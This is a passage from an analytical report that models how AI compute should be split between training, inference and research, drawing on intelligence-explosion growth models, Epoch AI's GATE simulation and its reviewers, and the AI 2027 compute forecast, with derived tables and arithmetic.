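*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the test for whether such a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Each small increase in T takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed dT/dt. If these times add up to a finite total as T goes to infinity, T reaches infinity after that amount of time.

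With q = ⅓, the term 3q − 1 is zero and the speed is T² ÷ 3. The total time is the integral of 3 ÷ T² from 1 to infinity, which is 3. With q = ½, the speed is (T² + 1) ÷ 4. The total time is then the integral of 4 ÷ (T² + 1) from 1 to infinity, which is 4 × (π/2 − π/4) = π, or about 3.14. The table gives the results for these two shares and three others (own calculation).

| Training share q | Inference share s | Chips at time 1 | Chips at time 2 | Time to 100 times the chips | Time to infinity |
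|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 4.06 | 5.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 3.02 | 3.49 |
| ⅓ | ⅔ | 2.3 | 9.0 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| ½ | ½ | 1.9 | 6.3 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.99 | 6.47 |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinite values literally, and treats the date at which the model reaches infinity as a sign that some factor outside the model must become dominant before then. The dates are still useful for comparing shares, and the times to a hundredfold increase put the five shares in the same order.

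With any q from 20% to 50%, the economy takes at most 5% longer than the shortest possible time to reach infinity. But growth is so fast near the end that even a small delay means a large difference in the number of chips at a given time. At time 2.9, the economy has 900 times its starting stock with q = ⅓ and 137 times with q = ½.

At time 1, the economy that uses only 1% of its chips for training has the most chips of the five, because nearly all its chips have been making more chips. It later falls behind because its AIs have hardly improved. Looking only at the early period would therefore make training seem wasteful.

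Too little inference delays infinity much more than too little training does. Cutting the training share from 10% to 1% moves infinity from time 3.49 to 5.39, while cutting the inference share from 10% to 1% moves it from 6.47 to 21.4. With very little training, the economy still grows exponentially, so even a small fraction of its chips eventually becomes a large number. Each further tenfold cut in the training share adds only about 2.3 units of time. An economy with very little inference makes few chips for either purpose, and each further tenfold cut in the inference share roughly triples the time (own calculation).

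### The fastest path

For c = 1, the table's share of one third is the best fixed share, and no plan that changes the share over time does better. We can show this by asking when it would help to change the order of building and training.

Suppose the economy uses one chip to build in one short period and to train in the next, instead of the other way round. Building first provides Tᶜ new chips one period earlier, and each of them can make Tᶜ more during that period, so the gain is T²ᶜ. But training comes one period later, so T is lower by one unit in the meantime. That reduces the output of the other chips doing inference. The chip that builds early also does so with a less well-trained model. The two losses add up to c × K × Tᶜ⁻¹. On the fastest path neither order is better, so the gain equals the loss:

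K = T¹⁺ᶜ ÷ c

To stay on this path, the economy must add (1 + c) × Tᶜ ÷ c chips for each unit of training. A training share q adds (1 − q) × Tᶜ ÷ q. Setting these equal gives

q = c ÷ (1 + 2c)

so the fastest path has a constant training share, because T cancels out (own derivation). Within this model, then, a fixed share needn't be just a simplification, though the best fixed value isn't the one half in Epoch AI's example.

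The economy in the table starts on the path, since K and T² are both 1. An economy with too few chips for its level of training should only build chips until it reaches the path, and one with too many should only train. With c = 0.5 and the same starting values, the path requires K = 2. The fastest plan puts every chip into inference until the stock has doubled, which takes 0.69 units of time, and then keeps q at 25%. Under this plan, the economy reaches infinity at time 4.69. Keeping q at 25% from the start takes 4.73, so the first stage makes little difference (own calculation).

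The fastest training share is always lower than the one-period answer, c ÷ (1 + c). Inference in the chip economy makes chips that can do training later, so using one chip for training now means having several fewer later. It is therefore better to build more chips first and delay some of the training. Epoch AI's post on the even split mentions a similar effect, listing time discounting among the reasons developers might use more compute for inference.

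As c rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the best inference share s falls from 67% to 40% under the one-period rule. On the fastest path it falls only from 75% to 62.5%, and it stays above 50% however large c is (own calculation). To grow as fast as possible, an economy should therefore use most of its chips for inference even if training is very productive.

### When training stops helping

All of this assumes that one percent more training always raises productivity by c percent. Epoch AI doesn't believe that this continues forever. It expects every task to have some level of training beyond which performance no longer improves in any meaningful way, so the economy gets increasing returns only for a limited number of doublings. Call that level T*. Once T reaches it, each chip doing inference makes T*ᶜ new chips per unit of time, however much more training the economy does. The first equation becomes

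dK/dt = (1 − q) × T*ᶜ × K

This is exponential growth at a constant rate of (1 − q) × T*ᶜ. The highest possible rate is T*ᶜ, which the economy reaches by moving every chip to inference. If it keeps q at ½, it permanently grows at half that rate. By the time its chip stock has grown a thousandfold, the chip stock of an economy that moved every chip to inference has grown a millionfold.

In the OpenAI calculation, moving all the chips to inference brought only a one-time gain in digital workers, because the growth of the chip stock didn't depend on the size of the workforce. In this model the workforce makes the chips, so the gap between the two economies grows without limit.

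The date when the economy moves all its chips to inference matters far more than the exact training share before then. Suppose that c is 1 and T* is 10. An economy with a training share of q = ⅓ reaches T* at time 2.70 with 100 times its starting chips, and one with q = ½ reaches it at time 2.74 with 50.5 times. If both then put all their chips into inference, the second economy stays about 0.11 units of time behind the first. If the second economy instead keeps half its chips in training for one unit of time after T*, it ends up with 148 times fewer chips than if it had switched at once (own calculation).

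A limit on useful training can also reverse the ranking of fixed shares. Without a limit, q = ½ reaches infinity sooner than q = 0.1. With T* = 10, the economy with q = 0.1 reaches the limit later, at time 3.27, but then grows at a rate of 9 instead of 5. It overtakes the economy with q = ½ at about 3.37, when both have about 1,200 times their starting chips. The fastest plan in the long run keeps q at c ÷ (1 + 2c) until T reaches T*, then lowers it to zero (own derivation).

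Training could also lose its effect gradually, for example if productivity rises with the logarithm of T instead of with a power of T. One percent more training then helps less and less, but never stops helping. In the long run, T grows at a rate close to (1 − q) × ln T, so the growth rate rises exponentially, at the rate 1 − q. Ord describes this type of growth as faster than exponential but not reaching infinity in finite time. A fixed training share of one half would halve the speed at which growth accelerates, which is again a permanent loss (own derivation).

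The argument for lowering q to zero is weaker if q includes research, as it does here. Better algorithms might still raise productivity after more training compute has stopped doing so. Cunningham and colleagues expect some of these improvements to run out too, causing only a temporary acceleration, which they call a growth spurt. For example, if the code that controls a chip's calculations already achieves half of its possible efficiency, it can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and might continue to do so. An economy would also need some training to teach its AIs about new products and events, so q should fall a long way after T*, but probably not to zero.

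Growth at a constant rate can still be very fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that the AI workforce could grow quickly enough for explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30% a year, even without increasing returns. The economy would then be rich and growing fast, so people might not notice that a fixed training share was holding it back.

### Which assumptions matter for the share

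Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its assumptions are unrealistic. Some affect only how fast the economy grows, and others affect the training share.

The assumption that the economy reinvests all its output is of the first kind. If it reinvests a fraction v and consumes the rest, growth after T* is v × (1 − q) × T*ᶜ. A training share of one half still halves the growth rate, and the fastest training share before T* is still c ÷ (1 + 2c), because v cancels out (own derivation).

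Depreciation makes the share more important. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, include it in their equation for machines that make more machines. If chips wear out at rate d, growth after T* is

(1 − q) × T*ᶜ − d

Suppose T*ᶜ is 50% a year and a fifth of the chips wear out each year. If every chip runs inference, the stock grows 30% a year. With q = ½ it grows 5%, so the fixed share reduces growth by five sixths, compared with half if no chips wore out. If 30% of the chips wore out each year, the stock would shrink with q = ½ (own arithmetic).

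Before T*, depreciation can even determine whether the economy takes off at all. With c = 1 and K = T = 1 at the start, the economy takes off only if d is less than

(1 − q) + √(2q(1 − q))

This limit is 1.33 for q = ⅓ and 1.21 for q = ½. If d is 1.25, a chip doing inference wears out before it has made a full replacement, so both economies shrink at first. With q = ⅓, the AIs improve enough to reverse the decline, but with q = ½, too few chips are making others, and the stock dwindles to nothing. The same happens with q = 0.01, because the AIs improve too slowly (own derivation).

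Depreciation also means that the fastest path no longer has a constant training share. Chips wear out but training doesn't, so it is better to do more of the training early. With d = 0.5, the fastest plan starts with training only, then lowers the training share q to 23% and lets it rise slowly towards one third. This plan reaches infinity at time 4.05, compared with 4.08 for a constant share of one third (own calculation), so a constant share is still a good approximation in this case.

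An economy also needs capital other than chips, such as buildings and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu included it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which they wrote before their chip model. Labour, human or digital, has a weight of 0.7 in output, and other capital has 0.3. They estimate that the hardware for one digital worker costs $15,000, assuming that a human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With these values, the economy grows more than 30% a year if it saves at least 20% of its output.

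Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation doesn't include training. If half of the chips did training that no longer helped, the hardware cost per digital worker would double to $30,000. Growth would fall by 38%, less than in the chip economy, because all the other capital would still be in use. To grow 30% a year, the economy would have to save 32% of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that if 30% of the capital wears out each year, the required saving rate doubles from 20% to 40%, which East Asian countries have reached. With half the chips in training as well, the rate would be 65% (own arithmetic).

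Because of falling prices and scarce inputs, doubling AI work buys or produces less than twice as many new chips. Suppose it multiplies the number of new chips by 2ᵃ, where a is less than 1. Growth then accelerates only if a × (1 + c) is greater than 1. With c = 1, a has to be above 0.5, and with c = 0.5, above 0.67 (own derivation). Erdil and Besiroglu derive a similar threshold of about 0.68 for an economy whose increasing returns come from ordinary research. They think actual economies are well above it.

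If an input is permanently scarce, growth after T* slows over time at any q, and in the long run economies with different fixed training shares grow at the same rate. An economy that wastes half its chips on training eventually takes 2ᵃ times as long to reach a given level as one that wastes none. At any given date in the long run, it has fewer chips by a factor of 2 to the power a ÷ (1 − a). This factor is 2 if a is 0.5 and about 500,000 if a is 0.95, so the loss can be enormous even though it is bounded (own derivation).

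The higher value of a may be closer to the truth for natural resources, at least for a while. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. But if land use grew in proportion to the number of chips, an economy on the fastest path with c = 1 would run out of land when accumulated training had risen only tenfold (own calculation). Villalobos and Atkinson expect the trade-off to work over a wider range than that, so scarce land could slow growth before training stopped helping.

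The last important assumption is that only AI labour limits how fast chips can make more chips. On the fastest path with c = 1, each doubling of the chip stock takes only 71% as long as the one before. Ord shows that nothing can reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop, falls towards zero. AI labour may not be able to make building a chip factory much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, where growth was about 10% a year for long periods and peaked at about 15%, as a precedent for how quickly an economy can expand.

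If construction and manufacturing times limit how fast chips can be made, moving more chips to inference adds few new ones. Keeping chips in training then slows growth only slightly, and the choice of q matters less than in any of the calculations above.

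## The GATE model, in which a planner chooses the share

In the chip economy, the worst mistake is to keep using chips for training after it stops helping. *GATE*, which Epoch AI published in the same month, avoids this mistake by letting a planner choose the share each year. The planner initially puts most of the compute into training and eventually puts in none. The training share should fall in two stages, because AI can do every task before it can do them all cheaply.

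GATE simulates the world economy from 2025 onwards. Each year the planner decides how much output to allocate to consumption, how much to invest in AI and in other capital, and how to divide compute between training and inference. The planner aims to maximise people's welfare over time, with a default discount rate of 5% a year. No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

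### From investment to effective compute

The planner can buy chips or fund research into better chips or better software. In GATE, these investments determine effective compute, C, which is usable chip capacity multiplied by software efficiency. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, whereas a better chip design improves only chips bought afterwards.

In GATE, chips wear out at 30% a year, and buying many at once raises their cost. With the default values, adding 10% to the stock within a year costs about a third more than the chips' normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price (own arithmetic). Software efficiency can rise at most 10,000-fold from its 2025 level, and waste heat eventually limits the number of chips the world can run.

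### From training compute to tasks

GATE ranks all tasks by the training compute AI needs to do them with the least possible inference compute. This amount of training compute is Tᵢ for task i and T* for the hardest task. As in the chip economy, T* is the level beyond which more training no longer helps. Its default value is about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ for the largest training run at the start of 2025.

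A model can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. Suppose up to x times the normal inference is useful. The hardest task that AI can do is then the one whose training requirement equals

E = T × x^(1/c)

In the paper's example, T is 10³⁰, x is 100 and c is 2, so E is 10³¹. The slope c is the training elasticity for tasks that need this extra inference. GATE's default of 2 means that ten times as much training replaces 100 times as much inference. Most recent measurements put c between about 0.5 and 1.5, which is less favourable to training.

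The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on E. Below a threshold T₀ it stays at its starting value f₀, which is 10% by default. Above T* it is 100%. In between,

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(E ÷ T₀) ÷ log(T* ÷ T₀)

so each tenfold increase in E adds the same number of tasks. By default, T₀ is about six orders of magnitude below T*, which means that each tenfold increase adds about 15% of all tasks (own arithmetic).

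This way of modelling automation comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson also introduced the "FLOP gap", the distance between T₀ and T*. The wider the gap, the more gradually AI takes over tasks. His median estimate of the training compute needed for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, close to GATE's default.

The curve explains why the planner begins with so much training. Tasks in GATE are complements, so doing more of one adds little unless the others increase too. The table shows how much unlimited inference could raise the economy's total labour if AI could do only some tasks and people moved to the rest (own derivation from GATE's default values).

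| Share of tasks AI can do | Required E (effective FLOP) | Labour with unlimited inference, relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10³⁰·⁶ or less | 1.3 |
| 30% | 10³¹·⁹ | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10³³·² | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10³⁵·⁸ | 345 |
| 100% | 10³⁶·⁵ | No limit |

At first, even an infinite number of digital workers would add only about 30% to labour. Training increases the number of tasks AI can do, which is worth far more than adding workers. This is consistent with the 90% training share for 2024 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites from GATE.

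GATE's starting share is unrealistic for the industry. The model begins with about 10²⁸ FLOP a year and treats all training as one continuous run, so using 90% of that compute for training would make the largest run about 180 times as large within a year (own arithmetic).

### From inference compute to digital workers

GATE uses the same formula for digital workers as the count for OpenAI, but applies it to each task separately:

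Nᵢ = Iᵢ ÷ bᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the inference compute the planner gives to task i. The compute per worker, bᵢ, is in effective FLOP per year and depends on training:

bᵢ = mᵢ × max(1, Tᵢ ÷ T)ᶜ

The minimum compute needed to run a worker, mᵢ, is 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. If the model has had enough training for a task, the term in brackets is 1 and the worker uses the minimum. Otherwise the worker needs extra inference compute, and the amount rises with the shortfall in training. The training elasticity is therefore 2 for tasks that need more training than the model has had and zero for all others.

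Training and inference compete for the same compute:

D + I ≤ C

D is the compute used for training this year, and I is the sum of the Iᵢ. The training share q is D ÷ C. Each year's D adds to T, which never falls.

### How training loses its value

In the paper's example, with x = 100 and c = 2, AI can do every task once E reaches T*, which happens when T is only a tenth of T*. More training can't add any tasks after that. But the hardest task's training requirement is still ten times the training the model has had, so a digital worker doing that task needs 10² = 100 times the minimum compute.

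How sharply training loses value at this point depends on whether people can change tasks. In GATE's default setting, people whose tasks AI takes over move freely to the remaining ones, so the last few tasks have plenty of workers and automating them adds little. In the alternative setting, nobody can change tasks, so every remaining task limits output until AI can do it. Training should then stay valuable until the end of the first stage, and the training share should fall more abruptly (own reasoning).

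In the second stage, training only reduces the compute needed to run digital workers. When the stage begins, about 15% of tasks still carry a penalty, but these include the tasks that need the most compute to run, and they use 89% of all inference compute. Further training reduces both the number of these tasks and the size of the penalty. The next table shows this process with GATE's defaults for everything except x, and ignores human labour. The economy-wide c is the percentage by which total digital labour rises when training compute rises by one percent (own derivation).

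| Training compute T | Tasks with a penalty | Running cost of the hardest task, relative to its minimum | Economy-wide c |
|---|---|---|---|
| T* ÷ 10 | 15% | 100 | 1.8 |
| T* ÷ 3.2 | 8% | 10 | 1.2 |
| T* ÷ 2 | 5% | 4 | 0.8 |
| T* | None | 1 | 0 |

Under the rule that training and inference should be in the ratio c, the best inference share would be 36% in the first row and 100% in the last. The rule is only a rough guide here, because the planner also inherits the training from earlier years, but it suggests that the training share declines throughout the second stage rather than dropping suddenly at the end.

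Finishing the training takes a lot of compute. Suppose 3.6 billion digital workers, one for each human worker, did the hardest task with 100 times the minimum compute it requires. They would use 3.6 × 10³⁵ FLOP a year, slightly more than all the training up to that point. The remaining training would take 2.8 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and it would save that much inference compute in about eight years. With ten times as many workers, it would do so in ten months (own arithmetic). The planner therefore completes the training sooner when the workforce is larger.

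Once T reaches T*, AI can do every task with the minimum compute. Training has no other use in the model, so q falls to zero and the inference share s rises to 100%. If half of the compute had been used for training until then, the digital workforce would double. Output would immediately rise by 57%, because labour has a weight of 0.65 in production and the stock of other capital would not yet have changed (own calculation).

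Epoch AI's documentation for the online version of GATE confirms that training compute falls to zero once the model reaches full automation, on the grounds that training is mainly useful for adding tasks. By the equations, no tasks are left to add at T* ÷ 10, but training remains worthwhile for a while because it reduces the compute needed to run AI. Training compute should therefore be zero at T*, but not necessarily at T* ÷ 10, when AI first becomes able to do everything.

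The second stage may be hard to see in a simulation. GATE's solver uses one-year steps and divides the tasks into 20 groups, so the last tenfold increase in training covers only about three groups (own arithmetic). In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub found the online model's curves too jagged and suggested smoothing them.

The length of the second stage depends on x and c. The paper's default for x is 100,000, much higher than in its example. With that default, AI could do every task once training compute reached T* ÷ 316, but running the hardest task would take 100,000 times its minimum compute. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the second stage would last 1.4 years in the example and 3.6 years with the default. With x at 100,000 and c at 1, it would last about seven years (own arithmetic). During this stage AI could do everything, but employing people might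 be cheaper for some tasks.

The date at which training stops is much more uncertain. In GATE, T* can be anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. If software efficiency also improved 70% a year, GATE's starting rate, the largest training run would reach the default T* about 12 years after the start of 2025. It would reach the bottom of the range after 8 years and the top after 16 (own arithmetic). These growth rates would probably not last that long, since training compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total compute.

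### What would keep the training share above zero

The fall to zero depends on the list of tasks being fixed. Epoch AI concedes in its documentation that in reality there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability, for which training would remain useful. Golub adds that automation may create new tasks, such as taking part in medical trials of AI-developed drugs.

Suppose new tasks make T* grow at a rate h. To keep up, the planner has to add h × T* of training each year, so

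q = h × T* ÷ C

If a year's compute equals T* and h is 5%, the training share is 5%. If compute then grows 20% a year, the share falls to 1.3% within ten years (own derivation). New tasks can therefore keep some training going indefinitely, but the training share stays constant only if their training requirements grow as fast as total compute.

GATE also assumes that training never goes out of date, although AI would still have to learn about new products and events. If a fraction d of its training went out of date each year, keeping T at T* would take a training share of d × T* ÷ C. With d = 30% and a year's compute again initially equal to T*, the training share would start at 30% and fall to about 5% after ten years if compute grew 20% a year (own derivation).

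Continual learning supports a constant training share when the learning is specific to each digital worker, but not when one update serves all of them. A worker might need to know one factory's machines or one patient's history, which would be of little use to other copies. If every worker used a tenth of its compute for such learning, q would stay at 10% however many workers there were (own arithmetic).

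GATE's largest omission is probably research compute. In the model, software progress depends on spending, and the compute constraint has no term for experiments. The starting level of spending, $5 billion a year, is 50,000 researchers multiplied by a salary of $100,000. OpenAI alone spent about that much on research and development compute in 2024, mostly on work other than final training runs. GATE's training share therefore leaves out most of what this report counts as q.

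GATE's parameters allow a rough estimate of how much research could change the split. In the long run, one percent more spending on software research raises software efficiency by 0.44%. If research compute had the same effect, the best split after T* would put 30% of compute into research. The 0.44% figure is low partly because, in GATE, some extra spending only raises prices. Without that adjustment the figure is 1.25%, and the best research share is 56% (own derivation, ignoring the delay before research improves software). Either share would remain best only until software neared its limit.

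Technical limits could instead end training early. The GATE paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips can severely limit training runs larger than about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Even with software at its maximum efficiency, T* would take about 3 × 10³² actual FLOP. With the default x, AI could do every task after about 10³⁰ FLOP (own arithmetic). Developers might therefore reach the end of the first stage but not the second. The training share would fall because a run couldn't use more chips, and the hardest tasks would stay expensive.

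### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reported that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the simulations, even with modest returns to research, effective compute grows enough to automate most tasks within two decades. Simulated economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year.

Potlogea and Ho put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and automation would capture much of that. The planner therefore invests heavily to bring automation forward, and spends most of the early money on compute for training because the few tasks AI can already do earn little.

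Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it has automated 50 to 70%. A planner who moved chips out of training after the first large gains would therefore give up much larger gains later.

Potlogea and Ho don't take these numbers literally, and consider it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, as the default simulation predicts. They also ran GATE with three additions that reduce growth. In these runs, developers gain less from research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and people can't move between tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. The first two additions reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual levels.

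Doubt about full automation would probably lower the training share as well. In these runs, investors initially see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. They therefore see a good chance that training beyond that point will be wasted, whereas inference on tasks AI can already do brings immediate returns. The investors learn that they were too pessimistic only when training passes the supposed limit (own reasoning).

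In a shorter guide to the online model, Epoch AI says that GATE's predictions depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns, and warns that the solver can fail to find the best plan. It recommends changing the parameters slightly to check whether a surprising result persists. The fuller documentation adds that GATE's predictions are probably poor for the period close to and after full automation, which is when the training share falls to zero.

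### What the reviewers questioned

Golub recommended the paper for publication but asked for a clearer justification of the trade-off between training and inference. Developers usually charge more per token for their largest models, so it isn't obvious that more training makes a task cheaper to run. A larger model could still be cheaper if it needed far fewer tokens.

By default, GATE assumes that ten times as much training compute cuts the compute needed to run a task to a hundredth. If the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, each token would take 3.2 times as much compute, so the model would have to use 316 times fewer tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data on science questions, models with ten times as much training used only 14 times fewer (own arithmetic). Developers can avoid part of the extra compute per token by training a small model for longer, but GATE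 probably still overstates how quickly training reduces the compute needed to run AI. With a lower c, the second stage would last longer and each step of training would save less.

Golub's main economic criticism is that GATE fixes the parameter that sets how strongly tasks depend on one another. He expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves, for example if AIs that once assisted experienced workers become their managers. The parameter also affects the training share. Unlimited inference on the first 10% of tasks would raise total labour by 88% at the weakest dependence GATE allows, but by only 14% at the strongest (own arithmetic). The weaker the dependence, the more reason the planner has to run AI early rather than keep training.

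Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, thought that GATE modelled the reinvestment of AI revenue in new chip factories better than earlier models, including Davidson's. In GATE, inference produces output now and can also fund more compute later. Shifting compute to inference early therefore reduces future training less than it would if the stock of chips were fixed.

Other critics think GATE is too aggressive, because it leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology. Some AI researchers think it is too cautious, because AIs in the model can't improve their own software quickly without very fast growth in the whole economy. That kind of improvement would presumably need a lot of research compute, which the model doesn't track.

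Golub also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other departures from the planner's choices would change the results. GATE has an optional adjustment for firms that capture only part of the benefit of research, but it applies to spending on chips and software, not to training compute. Even with the adjustment on, one planner carries out a single training run for the whole world and counts all its benefits. Competing developers would ignore the benefits to their rivals, so their training share could differ from the planner's at every stage.

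## The AI 2027 forecast, in which compute moves to AI research

GATE leaves out research compute, which eventually takes up most of a company's chips in Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027. In this April 2025 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. By the end of that year, OpenBrain uses 63% of its compute for experiments, synthetic data and AI researchers, and 13% for serving customers.

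The forecast describes one leading company, which has 15 to 20% of the world's compute, as it automates AI research. It ends in December 2027, before AI has automated all labour, so the 13% is not an estimate of the inference share after full automation. But the forecast suggests that s could fall a long way before that point.

### Six uses of one company's chips

The table shows the forecast shares. Only the row for customers clearly counts towards s.

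| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AIs that do research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring other AIs | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute (million H100-equivalents) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 |

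The chips that serve customers still increase about 24-fold, from roughly 80,000 to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the company's total grows 60-fold. The chips for experiments increase more than 500-fold (own arithmetic).

Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". For 2024, Dean took OpenAI's reported costs, which suggested an average of 250,000 H100s, and estimated what each activity would need:

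- **Training runs.** One pre-training run on 100,000 chips for four months, plus reinforcement learning on as many chips for two and a half months. Spread over the year, that is 54,000 chips, or 22% of the total, which leaves nearly half of the 40% unexplained (own arithmetic).
- **Synthetic data.** About 50,000 chips. A large unreleased model could produce 5 trillion tokens on them and the smaller GPT-4o 500 trillion, of which about one in 16 would be good enough to keep.
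- **Experiments.** A guess of 10,000 chips.
- **AIs that do research.** About 1,000 chips, enough to generate text for 16 minutes per employee per day.
- **Customers.** About 75,000 chips, enough for 2 trillion tokens a day at 10% utilisation. Dean compared this with a statement by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the company generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024.
- **Monitoring.** A model that costs a tenth as much to run checks half of all tokens, so monitoring needs a twentieth of the compute it watches over. This gives 2% for 2024 but only 1% for late 2027, where the table has 4% (own arithmetic).

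The shares for 2027 come from judgements about priorities. The company starts no new large pre-training run, so training takes a smaller share of its growing compute. It delays the release of its best models because they are so useful internally, and the customers' share falls. Dean limits the AI researchers to 6% of compute because running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses identical training shares for these years, so it presumably took them from AI 2027 and adds no independent support.

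### A million copies on 6% of the compute

By late 2027, 6% of the company's compute is about 1 million H100-equivalents. Dean assumes that the company has designed its own inference chip, with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, and uses 10,000 of these chips to run AI researchers.

As in Li and Bye's count of agents, memory limits the number of copies. A model with 10 trillion weights leaves about 11 terabytes of the chip's memory for caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. Each copy produces 45 tokens per second. The company could instead spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them, at 1,350 tokens per second each. Dean picks a point between these extremes and expects better algorithms to shrink the model to 2 trillion weights by the end of the year.

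The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is about 33 times human speed by the same measure. The summary's figures are equivalent to about 50 million researchers thinking at human speed, and the table's to about 20 million (own arithmetic).

Both figures may be too high for long tasks. With 262,000 tokens in each cache, as in Li's index, the same chip would hold 34 copies of the original model instead of 440 (own arithmetic). The company would still have far more AI researchers than it could have hired human ones. If the 13% of compute that serves customers ran copies equally efficiently, more than twice as many copies would work for customers as would do research.

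### What each chip could do instead

When people do AI research, the number of researchers limits how many experiments a company can design and interpret. Once AIs do the research, the company must choose whether to use each chip to run another AI researcher, run an experiment, or serve a customer. Serving customers brings in money now, which can buy more chips, while research makes the chips the company uses later more productive.

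OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example of such a choice. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. In the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Most of the freed chips therefore stayed in research, at least for that week.

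A company that divides its research budget well spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity, the percentage by which research increases when that input rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to infer elasticities from spending. Applied to AI 2027's 35% for experiments and 6% for AI researchers, the rule implies that one percent more compute for experiments increases research almost six times as much as one percent more AI researchers. If the elasticities are constant and these are the only two inputs, doubling the AI researchers increases research by 11%, while doubling the compute for experiments increases it by 81% (own derivation).

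### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

An AI researcher can propose ideas much faster than a company can test them. The company has to run experiments because most ideas fail, and some that work in a small model fail in a large one. If researchers and experiments are poor substitutes, extra researchers soon add almost nothing. Suppose the company starts from AI 2027's split and the elasticity of substitution is one half, meaning that a one percent change in the relative cost of the two inputs changes their best ratio by half a percent. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would increase research by only 17% (own derivation).

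Nobody has a good measurement of this elasticity. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider those findings inconclusive and suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

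Training compute could also be the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that past algorithmic improvements helped mostly at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a company has enough training compute to exploit it, so a company that moved chips from training to research would find algorithms it couldn't benefit from. But researchers may have found mainly large-scale improvements because training runs were growing, which made those improvements the ones worth looking for.

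The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that some experiments are more valuable than others. A researcher with good judgement tests the most promising ideas, uses the smallest model needed to answer the question, and stops failing runs early. If AIs' better choices halved the compute needed for the same progress, the company in AI 2027 could cut experiments from 35% of its compute to 17.5% and raise s from 13% to about 30%.

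The company might prefer to use the compute that better judgement saves for more research. If it kept 41% of its compute for researchers and experiments combined, and the elasticity of substitution between them were one half, the best share for experiments would fall only from 35% to 33%, and the share for researchers would rise from 6% to 8% (own derivation). Better judgement would then reduce the compute needed per discovery without freeing any chips for customers.

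AI 2027 relies on both the bottleneck argument and the reply to it. Dean allocates so much compute to experiments because of the bottleneck. But in the forecast, AI's multiplier on research progress also rises from 4 to 2,000 during 2027, while compute for experiments rises only about fivefold (own arithmetic). Most of that acceleration would have to come from better ideas and better-chosen experiments.

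There is little evidence yet that AIs choose experiments much better than people. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. The comparison doesn't measure how much compute better decisions save. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the tokens agents produce. Experiments per researcher there reached a record in August 2026, partly because OpenAI had more compute. So far, agents seem to have helped researchers run more experiments, but there is less evidence that they have reduced the number of experiments needed.

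### How strongly AI research feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in AI capability would have to increase research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply together the return to research, how much research responds to capability, and how much capability responds to better algorithms.

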